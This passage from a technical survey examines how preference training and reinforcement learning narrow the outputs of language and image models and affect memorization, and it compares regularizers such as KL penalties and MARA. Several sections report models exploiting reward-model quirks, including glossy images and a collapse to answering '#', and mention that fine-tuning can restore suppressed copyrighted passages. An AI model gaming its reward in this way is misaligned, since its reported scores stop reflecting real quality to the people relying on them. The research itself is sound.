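Tomihari divides each update into two parts, and this analysis covers only one of them. The analysis also depends on rewards being positive, because a penalized token loses probability in the same way.

### Lost errors and lost variety

Variety among wrong answers is not worth keeping. For example, if a base model gets a problem right half the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails, training it to be right every time will reduce the diversity of its outputs.

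On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real loss of variety. They calculated semantic diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. Dividing the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers indicates how much of the loss was narrowing among correct answers.

Suppose the base model gives eight correct answers and eight wrong ones. The average distance is 0.1 between two correct answers, 0.3 between a correct and a wrong answer, and 0.4 between two wrong ones. Of the 120 pairs, 28 contain two correct answers, 64 contain one and 28 contain none, so overall diversity, the average distance across all pairs, is 0.28. If training makes all 16 answers correct and leaves them as varied as the correct ones were before, overall diversity falls to 0.10, and the whole loss comes from removing errors. If the average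 distance between correct answers also falls to 0.05, overall diversity drops by 0.23 and diversity among correct answers drops by 0.05. About 22% of the loss then comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

The share varied between tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

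Among correct programs, a comparison of program structure showed more narrowing than the general measure of meaning did.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, it gains less from voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting helps only if the errors differ. On school mathematics, voting over 16 answers added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to the final Think model's, which was already at 93% and had little room to improve. It is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

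On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate. The most frequent answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test, so voting made that error more consistent.

### Image models tuned on a reward

The formula for the optimum applies to any output with a reward, including images. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives it for diffusion models and shows that as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring image, if no other image ties with it. In the paper's examples, versions of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore, a reward model for images, produced images with similar subjects and compositions for the same prompt.

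Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in FLUX.1-dev, a widely used image model. They tuned the model using rewards from HPS-v2.1, a network trained on human comparisons of pictures. Their 3,200 test prompts are split equally among requests for particular kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting or colour. The table compares the original model with versions tuned by two reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and by the researchers' own method. Higher figures mean more variety, except for faces.

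| Model | Reward | Similarity of faces | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

With Flow-GRPO, the reward rose by 18% while style coverage fell by three-quarters. The tuned models drew nearly the same face for prompts that described different people, and kept to one look when a prompt asked for black and white. Because this collapse occurs across prompts, a test that only compared several pictures for one prompt could miss it.

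Chen and colleagues blame the reward model's quirks, especially its high scores for smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt asks for something else. Some of the gain in reward therefore probably didn't reflect better pictures. With Flow-GRPO, the score from a separate predictor of aesthetic quality fell from 6.42 to 5.89, and the score on a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects fell from 0.66 to 0.52. The outputs narrowed because one look scored slightly higher than the others and the optimization was strong enough to exploit the difference. Typicality in the sense of *Verbalized Sampling* plays no obvious part here.

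Chen and colleagues' method estimates the direction of this bias and corrects the reward for it. The resulting model scored higher than the original FLUX on the uncorrected reward, and its pictures were more varied on all four measures. So, at least for this reward model, a higher score did not require a narrower range of pictures.

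## Whether preference training makes models reproduce existing text

A chatbot can give nearly the same answer every time without copying it from existing text. Researchers have looked for copying by comparing models' answers with web text, the examples developers used in post-training (all the training after pretraining), and other answers to the same prompt. The results differ a good deal between these comparisons.

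### Phrases found on the web

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. It relies on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For a minimum length L, a word counts as unique if no n-gram of L or more words that includes it appears in a large collection of web pages. The index adds up the share of unique words over a range of minimum lengths:

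Creativity Index = Σ uniq(text, L).

Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one six-word phrase from the web, and no other run of five or more words appears there. The share of unique words is 0.7 at minimum lengths of 5 and 6, and 1 at 7 or more. Summing these shares over lengths from 5 to 11 gives an index of 6.4 out of a possible 7.

Lu and colleagues compared the base models GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo with their preference-trained versions by having them continue novels from an opening sentence. They then looked for matches in the web collection, which held 900 million documents. In a sample of 600 texts, the index was on average 30.1% lower after preference training when only exact matches counted, and 8.9% lower when near-matches with similar meanings also counted.

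Counting near-matches can only lower a score. The second figure implies that if a base model scores 100 on exact matches and its preference-trained version scores 70, the base model scores 77 or less once near-matches are counted. Much of the base models' wording was therefore new but close in meaning to something on the web. Preference training seems to have changed the phrasing more than the content, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the models learned a style that people like.

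A lower index does not prove copying, because overused stock phrases also lower it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a matched phrase may come from many documents.

One test by Aerni and colleagues comes closer to separating stock phrasing from memorized text. They asked chatbots to write news articles about real events from before and after the models' training cutoffs. The share of text that matched the web was almost twice as high for the earlier events, although the conventions of news writing were the same. Part of that gap may come from names and quotations that any reporter would repeat. The test also included no base models, so it can't show whether preference training increased the overlap.

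### Whether new phrases are good phrases

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, object to treating n-gram novelty as creativity. They paid 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models. A marked expression counted as creative if the writers judged that it made sense on its own, made sense in context and seemed original.

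About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not creative by this standard. A high figure was likely, because the writers found only about 7% of all expressions original. Each standard deviation increase in novelty went with roughly double the odds that an expression was creative, but a quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average.

They also found that in text by two OLMo models, the more novel an expression was, the less likely it was to make sense in context. Human writing didn't show this pattern. One expression that failed in context, from GPT-5, describes blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Some of the 30.1% fall from base to preference-trained models may therefore be a loss of odd or garbled wording, which wouldn't make the writing worse. This doesn't affect the index as a measure of how much wording a model reuses.

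### A model family that copied less

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a later model family. It measured reuse in Llama 3.1 8B and in Tulu 3, a chat model built on it. Its version of the Creativity Index is an average over lengths from 5 to 11 words, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
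|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index, stories | 0.378 | 0.352 | 0.488 |
| Creativity Index, poems | 0.472 | 0.548 | 0.654 |
| 11-word matches, stories | 17.3% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| 11-word matches, poems | 12.4% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| 11-word matches, speeches | 22.3% | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Web passages continued from their opening | 33.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| Book passages continued from their opening | 16.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
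| Famous texts recited on request | 26.5% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

For stories and speeches, supervised fine-tuning slightly increased long matches, and the later stages reduced them. Neither study explains why the index fell in one and rose in the other, though they used different models, web collections and sampling settings. Still, the Tulu results show that preference training doesn't always make a model's wording less original.

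Whether preference training increases or reduces copying may depend on what the preference data rewards. Chen and colleagues built 16,000 pairs in which the rejected text was a web passage that the model had memorized and the preferred text was a paraphrase. After DPO on these pairs, the base model continued only 1.6% of the book passages, and its rate of reciting famous texts fell from 26.5% to 1.5%.

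Ordinary preference training had no such effect on recitation, as the last row of the table shows. Tulu 3 still had the texts memorized, and it may have continued fewer passages only because a chat model no longer treats a book fragment as text to continue.

### Sentences that recur across answers

After preference training, the clearest increase is in how often models reuse their own phrases. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected 100 continuations of each of 80 short prompts from base and preference-trained models. They restricted the base models to a narrower set of likely tokens so that both kinds of model had similar n-gram variety overall.

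For each prompt, the researchers found the 25-token string, about a sentence long, that appeared in the most answers. On average, about a quarter of the preference-trained model's answers contained it, so two answers to the same prompt both contain it at least 6% of the time. The most common 10-token string appeared in 60% of answers, almost twice as many as with the base model.

Li and colleagues then lined up the 100 answers with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. Answers to a question about Python and JavaScript contained several identical passages in the same order, with varied text in between. Averaged over all the prompts, the overlap was greatest near the beginning and end of the answers. The researchers call the repeated passages anchor spans and suggest that they serve as an outline, since fixed points make the rest of a long answer more predictable and so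 easier to keep coherent.

This is mode collapse at the level of sentences, but it is not evidence of copying, because Li and colleagues compared the answers with one another rather than with the training data.

The preference-trained models were also worse than their base models at predicting web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and news stories, and they remained worse after further training on the same kinds of text. This suggests that they had not moved toward existing text in general. But these results are averages over many documents, so a few passages could still have become more likely.

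### What a reward passes on about its training examples

In RLHF, the preference data reaches the language model only through the reward model. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested how much of the data still gets through. They generated 6,554 Python programs and hid part of each one. In some programs the hidden part was a line of code, and in others a file path that looked like private information, such as a path with a folder named after someone.

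The researchers counted an example as memorized if the trained model reproduced the missing code almost exactly and a control model that had never trained on the examples did not. They needed the control because models can often guess code they haven't seen. The RLHF experiments used a small Gemini model. For comparison, they trained two Gemma models with IPO, a method similar to DPO that also learns directly from preference data.

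| How the examples entered training | Lines of code memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning for sensitive data. Their results for lines of code support this, though they tested the two methods on different models. For file paths, however, IPO reproduced almost as little as RLHF did. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) reaches a similar ranking through theory, arguing that DPO overfits the preference data more than PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF.

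The difference comes from how much information about the hidden text each kind of training gives the model. Fine-tuning supplies the correct next token at every position. Suppose the hidden text is 64 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of one in four. Fine-tuning then supplies all 128 bits that the model lacks. In reinforcement learning, the model never receives the hidden text. It writes its own completion and gets back a single number, which carries at most one bit if the score is either good or bad. At these odds, the model would write the exact text about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, so the reward model would practically never score it.

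A reward model could in theory lead a language model step by step to an existing text, but only if its score rose as the output's wording got closer to that particular text.

The formula for the optimum of reward minus a KL penalty allows copying. Suppose a training example has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the reference model and a reward 5 points above everything else. With β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies its odds by e⁵⁰, which raises its probability to only about 5 in a billion. With β at 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, and the optimum is to produce that example practically every time. However, training can't find this optimum without first sampling the example, so the premise about the strength of optimization fails here. DPO and IPO avoid this search problem because their training objective includes the probability of the preferred text, so each update acts on that text directly.

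Reward models do memorize, but mostly things other than wording. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets. They measured how much better it predicted a rater's choice when that choice was in its training data than when it was not. Much of the memorization was of easy cases, in which the rater strongly preferred one answer. In the dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, the models also relied heavily on clues to which chatbot had written an answer. On new comparisons, they relied on simple features such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. A reward based on such features can pass on a preference for one chatbot's style without any of its sentences.

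When Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the model ended up answering every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the examples, and the researchers had labelled all the lines good, so the reward model had probably learned to favour comments. The model had collapsed completely to one output that exploited the reward model, but that output contained no information about any particular program. A second reward model, trained only on the file paths, also produced no demonstrable memorization, even with the same weak penalty.

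Text that a model memorized before reinforcement learning is more likely to persist. In a separate test, the model memorized 319 lines of code during fine-tuning and still reproduced 43% to 47% of them after reinforcement learning. For file paths, the result depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, that rate was unchanged with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, but fell to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005. A strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so it retains more of what it had already memorized.

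### Mistakes that earn a reward

A reward that is only a single number can still make a model memorize text it wrote itself. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models to write out their reasoning before answering factual questions, and based the reward only on the final answer. If a model wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then correctly named it as the highest mountain, the false statement received the same credit as the right answer.

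The researchers extracted false statements like this from correct attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They measured how often the model chose its own falsehood before and after the update that rewarded it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For falsehoods the models produced on questions outside the training set, it rose by only 0.17 points, so a general narrowing of the models' outputs cannot explain the difference.

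Models memorized statements they had retracted later in their reasoning just as well as other statements. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that memorization was strongest on hard questions, and they suggest that the training algorithm, GRPO, may explain why. GRPO takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the question, and divides by their standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is correct, that attempt gets a weight of 2.65. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38. A false statement in a lone correct attempt is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in any of seven correct attempts.

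These findings are compatible with those on code completion because reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the model sampled when it earned a high reward. Those samples almost never contain a hidden line of code, but by definition they include the model's own falsehoods.

A KL penalty barely helped. On one of the two datasets, it reduced the average rise from 5.66 points to 5.14. The researchers tried only a very light penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, so a stronger one might do better. Choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, but the models also assigned higher probability to the false statements themselves after the update, which suggests the effect isn't limited to multiple choice.

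### Recovering post-training data

Pappu and colleagues looked for particular examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead let models generate text freely. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, which developers introduce in post-training. The model wrote questions and answers much like those in its post-training data.

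Standard string comparison found almost no copies among 100,000 samples. The researchers used a neural network to compare a million samples by meaning, and estimated that string comparison had missed at least 90% of the memorized material. In one example, the model reproduced a training question about powers of 12 and 6 and its worked solution, but changed most of the multiple-choice options. The similarity was 0.70 by string comparison, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a copy, but 0.99 by meaning.

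This shows that earlier counts based on matching strings could be much too low. It doesn't show how much higher the true count is, because the main analysis compares the samples only with the training set. Post-training data contains many questions built from the same template, so a new question from the same source might also score very high. A held-out set would show how often that happens.

The samples were useful as training data, whether or not they were copies. A new model fine-tuned on about 930,000 of them came close to the original on most tests, though it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with the original's 66%. Barbero and colleagues point out that a developer who trains on another model's outputs may therefore be training partly on that model's training data.

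Their most surprising result is that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on questions with known answers, reproduced some of its training questions word for word, including one about dividing polynomials. Training raised the probability of some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Pappu and colleagues had found that fewer than 0.5% of prompts were memorized even after 70 passes through the data. These findings can both be true because a small share of a large dataset is still many questions.

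Barbero and colleagues could not explain the increase, because the objective rewards answers, not questions. Models may often restate a question while reasoning about it, so that rewarding the response also reinforces the question. The training may also have made all mathematics questions more likely, in which case unseen questions would show a similar rise.

### Books that remain in memory

Work from 2026 on commercial models suggests that post-training hides memorized books more than it erases them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further fine-tuning could bring back long verbatim passages of copyrighted books that a model's safeguards had suppressed. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports recovering long passages from four commercial models. These results fit the table for Tulu 3, in which the model continued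 far fewer passages but recited famous texts as well as before. A low rate of copying in ordinary use is therefore only weak evidence that the model no longer holds the text, though it is good evidence about what users will receive.

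## What each regularizer prevents and what it leaves open

A regularizer is a change to training that steers an optimizer away from high-scoring solutions that nobody wants. The argument that optimization leads to copying and repetition no longer holds if a regularizer makes any of its four premises false, but some remedies for one failure make another worse. The last two rows of the table list changes that developers make when sampling from a finished model.

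| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Copying | Mode collapse | Exploiting the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Strong optimization | Preserves text already memorized | Slows it, but leaves rare answers rare | Main use |
| Equal shares for good answers | Where the top scores lie | Little direct effect | Main use | Can worsen it |
| More, cleaner or noisier data | A finite set of examples | Main use | Little direct effect | No effect |
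| Rejecting near-copies in training | No reward for novelty | Main use | No effect | No effect |
| Guidance away from memorized images | Where the top scores lie | Main use | Little direct effect | No effect |
| Asking for several answers | Where the top scores lie | No effect | Main use | No effect |

### What the KL penalty holds in place

When a model is trained to maximize reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, its odds between two answers at the optimum are the reference model's odds times e^(reward gap/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that a model can lose its variety even when training reaches the optimum.

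When two correct answers earn the same reward, as they usually do when a program checks mathematics, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. If the reference model gives one answer 15 times as often as the other, so does the optimum. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less common but doesn't change this ratio.

Small reward gaps have a large effect. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7 when β is 0.05, by about 22,000 when β is 0.01, and by more than 10⁴³ when β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting.

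Tuning β can't solve both problems. In one of their simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 is 6.7 times as likely under the reference as another with a reward of 1. At a β of 0.15, the first answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the second. At 0.10 the second is 1.8 times as likely as the first, and at 0.05 it is 22 times as likely. The two are equally likely only at a β of about 0.13, and making a third answer as likely as either of them would generally require a different value.

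*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy terms keep the probability of every option above zero, provided its probability under the reference is also above zero. The paper describes this as preventing mode collapse, which appears to contradict the point above, but in the earlier example of five equally good jokes, joke E met that standard with a probability of 0.00002.

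The KL penalty is better at stopping a model from exploiting the judge. Suppose gibberish is e⁵⁰ times less likely than a sensible answer under the reference, and the judge mistakenly scores it 2 points higher. The sensible answer remains more likely as long as β is above 2/50, or 0.04. At a β of 0.02, the gibberish becomes e⁵⁰ times more likely than the sensible answer.

The penalty protects memorized text in the same way. If the reference model tends to recite a passage and a paraphrase earns no higher reward, the optimum favors the recitation over the paraphrase at least as strongly as the reference model does. This fits the code-completion experiments by Pappu and colleagues, in which a model kept the file paths it had memorized when the penalty was strong and lost most of them when it was weak. In the same study, weakening the penalty also led a model to answer every prompt with "#".

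He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to keep the protection while limiting reward gains less. In a small simulation with a toy diffusion model trained on a mixture of Gaussian distributions, a large β kept the model from raising its reward, and a small one made it collapse. For image generators, their method penalizes only the pictures whose rewards look least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. It finds them by taking the share of the batch that a picture beats under the training reward and subtracting the average share it beats under two other reward models. A picture that beats 90% of the batch under the training reward but an average of 20% under the other two gets 0.7, a strong sign of an undeserved score.

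One test rewarded legible text in pictures. Ordinary tuning produced readable shop signs in noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds, while the selective penalty kept the pictures more realistic. To counter mode collapse, the method also adds reward for good pictures that differ from the rest of the batch. But the method would miss a flaw that all three reward models share. It also replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained model from time to time, so the penalty no longer ties the model to its starting point.

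### Why reversing the divergence is not a cure

Since KL(P‖Q) penalizes omissions heavily, an obvious idea is to replace the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), with the forward version, KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that case:

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where R(y) is the reward and Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers have the same reward, they have the same denominator, and the reference's odds survive unchanged.

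Forward KL softens the effect of unequal rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, then at a β of 0.01 the better one leads by about 20 to 1, compared with about 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. At a β of 0.001, it leads by about 200 to 1 under forward KL. The forward penalty becomes infinite if an answer's probability falls to zero, but an answer can still become very rare.

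Some researchers still attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that minimizing reverse KL leaves models prone to collapse, and instead trains the model to match a distribution based on the rewards. Whether the direction matters depends partly on what the network can represent. If it can represent the target distribution exactly, both directions of KL have the same minimum.

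*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case where the network can't represent the target distribution. With rewards of 0 and 1, lowering β moves the target toward the reference model with all wrong answers removed. As β falls, wrong answers are penalized so heavily that the best policies the network can represent put nearly all their probability on a few right answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

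Training can also narrow outputs more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. The optimum would have kept both numbers in use unless the base model's preference was extreme.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes the mechanism as a rich-get-richer loop, because the training signal for an outcome grows with how often the model already produces it. Suppose a model gives right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Standard training on average reward then pushes A's score up four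 times as strongly as B's.

The proposed remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. In this example, B's score then rises four times as fast as A's, and the pushes cancel only when A and B each have a probability of one half.

### Equal shares for good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' own method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps the KL penalty but changes the reward. It leaves the reward alone for any answer below a quality threshold. For an answer y above the threshold, the new reward is

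R(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

where z, the anchor, is the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. The rarer a good answer is under the reference, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer ends up with the same probability.

With the five jokes and a β of 0.1, joke A is the anchor and gets no bonus. Joke E, which is five times rarer, gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 5, or 0.16. At the optimum each joke has a 20% chance, and the self-collision probability is 0.20, compared with 0.27 for the reference model. MARA therefore makes the output more varied than the reference model's. That may be welcome in brainstorming, but it would be wrong for a model meant to imitate how often people give each survey answer.

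In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. The results were weaker when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on open-ended requests. The average number of clearly different kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.88 to 3.96 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.14 to 4.62 with MARA, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with every method. MARA's outputs did score highest on a reward model not used in training.

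In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for a standard method, but its molecules did not cover a larger number of structurally distinct groups.

Equal shares also weaken the protection against exploiting the judge. If the gibberish from the earlier example scores above the threshold, its bonus offsets its tiny reference probability, and at the optimum it becomes as common as any sensible answer. In practice, training would first have to sample the gibberish, which is unlikely if it starts out e⁵⁰ times rarer.

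**Preference matching** drops the reference model from the penalty. It maximizes the average of r(y) − log π(y), which makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r(y)) at the optimum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the outputs then match the raters' split. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, it appears 1.5 times as often. With an ordinary KL penalty, a β of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, it would appear 58 times as often.

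This suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 10% of raters prefer a wrong answer to the right one, the model gives the wrong answer once for every nine right ones. Bad answers can also be likely in total because there are so many of them. If there is one good answer and a million poor ones, each scoring 5 points lower, the model is about 6,700 times as likely to give a poor answer as the good one. Any practical version for text therefore has to exclude unnatural strings.

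**Entropy maximization** leads to a similar formula. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for the most varied policy whose average reward is at least as high as that of ordinary RLHF. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's reward and λ depends on the required quality. Preference matching is the case where λ is 1. Both methods make equally rewarded answers equally likely, but an answer's probability still grows exponentially with its reward.

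A second version also limits the KL divergence from the reference. Its solution raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1, which flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. The researchers' settings imply a power of 0.71, which would lower joke A's probability from 0.40 to 0.34 and raise joke E's from 0.08 to 0.11.

On four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the version without a KL limit scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average diversity than the RLHF baseline, which scored between 37 and 42. Its quality ratings from GPT-4o were slightly higher too. The version with a KL limit was also more varied than the baseline, but its quality was lower on the two Llama models.

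The theory may not explain these gains. The version without a KL limit used a λ of 250. At the optimum, that would make an answer that 60% of raters prefer about 10⁴⁴ times as likely as its rival. The models trained for only one pass through the data, so they presumably stopped far short of the optimum. The setting also violates a condition in the proof that this version has higher entropy than the one with a KL limit.

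When Pan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding entropy on every output made the average reward fall sharply. A model could improve its objective by becoming more random even when its answer was wrong. Restricting the entropy term to correct answers made training much more stable. The new methods were then about as accurate as RLHF on a single attempt, but more accurate when the model had many attempts, especially on hard problems.

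### Limiting the fit to the sample

The remedies discussed so far do little to reduce copying from a small training set. The simplest way to reduce it is to stop training early, in the period Bonnaire and colleagues found after the model begins to produce good images and before it begins to produce copies.

Early stopping is hard to time because a network may learn different parts of its data at different speeds. In Bai and colleagues' experiments with GANs on CIFAR-10, cars and ships were easier to learn than birds and frogs, and also easier to memorize. A single stopping point could therefore come too late for the cars and too early for the frogs. Stopping when the FID starts to worsen isn't reliable either, because GANs can memorize before then.

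Another approach is to hide part of the training data from the network. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, did this for diffusion models as follows:

1. They chose a noise level and made one noisy version of each training image, which stayed the same throughout training.
2. Above that noise level, the network trained only on the noisy versions, with more noise added.
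3. Below it, the network trained on the clean images as usual.

Making only one noisy version of each image is important because it hides the original. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and its noisy version has 0.9. Ordinary training draws fresh noise each time, and the average over many draws reveals the 0.6. A network that only receives the 0.9 can memorize it perfectly without learning the original value. At low noise the network can copy fine details, such as skin texture, but by then the overall composition is already settled.

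The researchers also give a theoretical reason for allowing memorization at low noise. If a training set contains only one photograph of a rare animal, a model that ignores it will probably do badly on the whole species. Their lower bound on a model's error includes a term for such one-off examples, and when the data contains many rare groups, the term's weight is at least about 1/n for n training images. With enough noise, the rare animal looks much like other animals, so not memorizing the photograph adds little error.

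The table shows results for photographs of faces. An output counts as a copy if its similarity to a training photograph, measured with the vision model DINOv2, exceeds 0.9.

| Training photographs | Copies, ordinary training | Copies, noised data | FID, ordinary training | FID, noised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.21 | 15.05 |
| 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.26 | 11.30 |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.42 | 6.46 |

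The method reduced copying considerably on the two smaller sets without making the pictures worse. Collecting more photographs worked even better, since ordinary training on 3,000 produced almost no copies. The percentages aren't exact copying rates because they rely on a fixed threshold rather than a held-out baseline, but the comparison within each row is fair.

Training on noisy images alone reduced the copies to 10.6% with 300 photographs, but raised the FID to 27.92. A very low or very high noise level brings back the copying seen in ordinary training.

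Training on noised data barely reduces copying when a prompt singles out a training image. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned pictures, noised data lowered the average similarity between an output and its nearest training picture only from 0.378 to 0.373. A method aimed at the captions reduced it to 0.208, and combining the two reduced it to 0.192. The combination worsened the FID from 18.18 with ordinary fine-tuning to 20.74.

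Removing duplicates from the training data does reduce prompted copying, though it works better against exact copies than against product templates.

### Rejecting near-copies during training

Memorization rejection, which Bai and colleagues proposed for GANs, addresses the lack of any reward for novelty in the objective. Before each generator update, the program measures the distance between a generated picture and the nearest training photograph. If the picture is too close, the program discards it and draws another, so the generator is not rewarded for moving a good picture even closer to a training example. The discriminator still trains on all the pictures, including the near-copies.

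On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training photograph to its nearest neighbour was 0.15. With BigGAN, thresholds up to 0.13 reduced copying with hardly any effect on FID. Higher thresholds reduced copying further but made the pictures worse, and some copying remained even at 0.16. The distance calculations as much as doubled the training time.

A generator could learn to exploit the distance measure without becoming more original. Bai and colleagues checked for this by measuring distances with several other networks, and found less copying with those too.

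Data augmentation, which trains a GAN on randomly altered images, stops the discriminator from overfitting and improves picture quality. But of the three GANs that Bai and colleagues tested without rejection, the one with augmentation copied the most. That model was also the most complex, so augmentation may not have been the cause.

Rejection does nothing about mode collapse. A generator that keeps returning the same ten new pictures would pass the distance check every time.

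### Steering away from a memorized image

Developers who can't retrain an image model can change how they sample from it. Zhao and colleagues modified the guidance formula so that it pushes away from the prediction likely to produce a copy:

ε_guided = ε_none + s(ε_safe − ε_none) − r(ε_prompt − ε_none).

As in ordinary guidance, ε_prompt and ε_none are the noise predictions with and without the prompt. The setting s controls the attraction to ε_safe, and r controls the repulsion from ε_prompt. To get ε_safe, the program runs the same prompt but weakens the influence of any token that draws unusually strong attention, for example more than three standard deviations above the average. Such tokens often trigger a memorized image. Repulsion alone could ruin the picture, so ε_safe gives the sampler a better direction to follow.

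The researchers tested prompts known to produce copies. For exact copies in Stable Diffusion v1.4, average SSCD similarity to the training image fell from 0.875 to 0.079. The score for how well images matched their prompts also fell, from 0.346 to 0.266. Some of this drop is probably harmless, since a copied image should match its caption unusually well. For templates in the same model, similarity fell only from 0.776 to 0.517, and an earlier method did slightly better. In version 2.0, template similarity fell from 0.735 to 0.193.

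The memorized images remain in the model's weights. This may be acceptable for a company that controls the sampling, but anyone who downloads an open model can use ordinary guidance instead.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy for language models that needs no access to the model's weights. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Even a model that always returns its most likely output should then give some variety, because the most likely list of five jokes is not the same joke five times. The researchers argue that asking for probabilities also prompts the model to approximate the range of answers it learned in pretraining.

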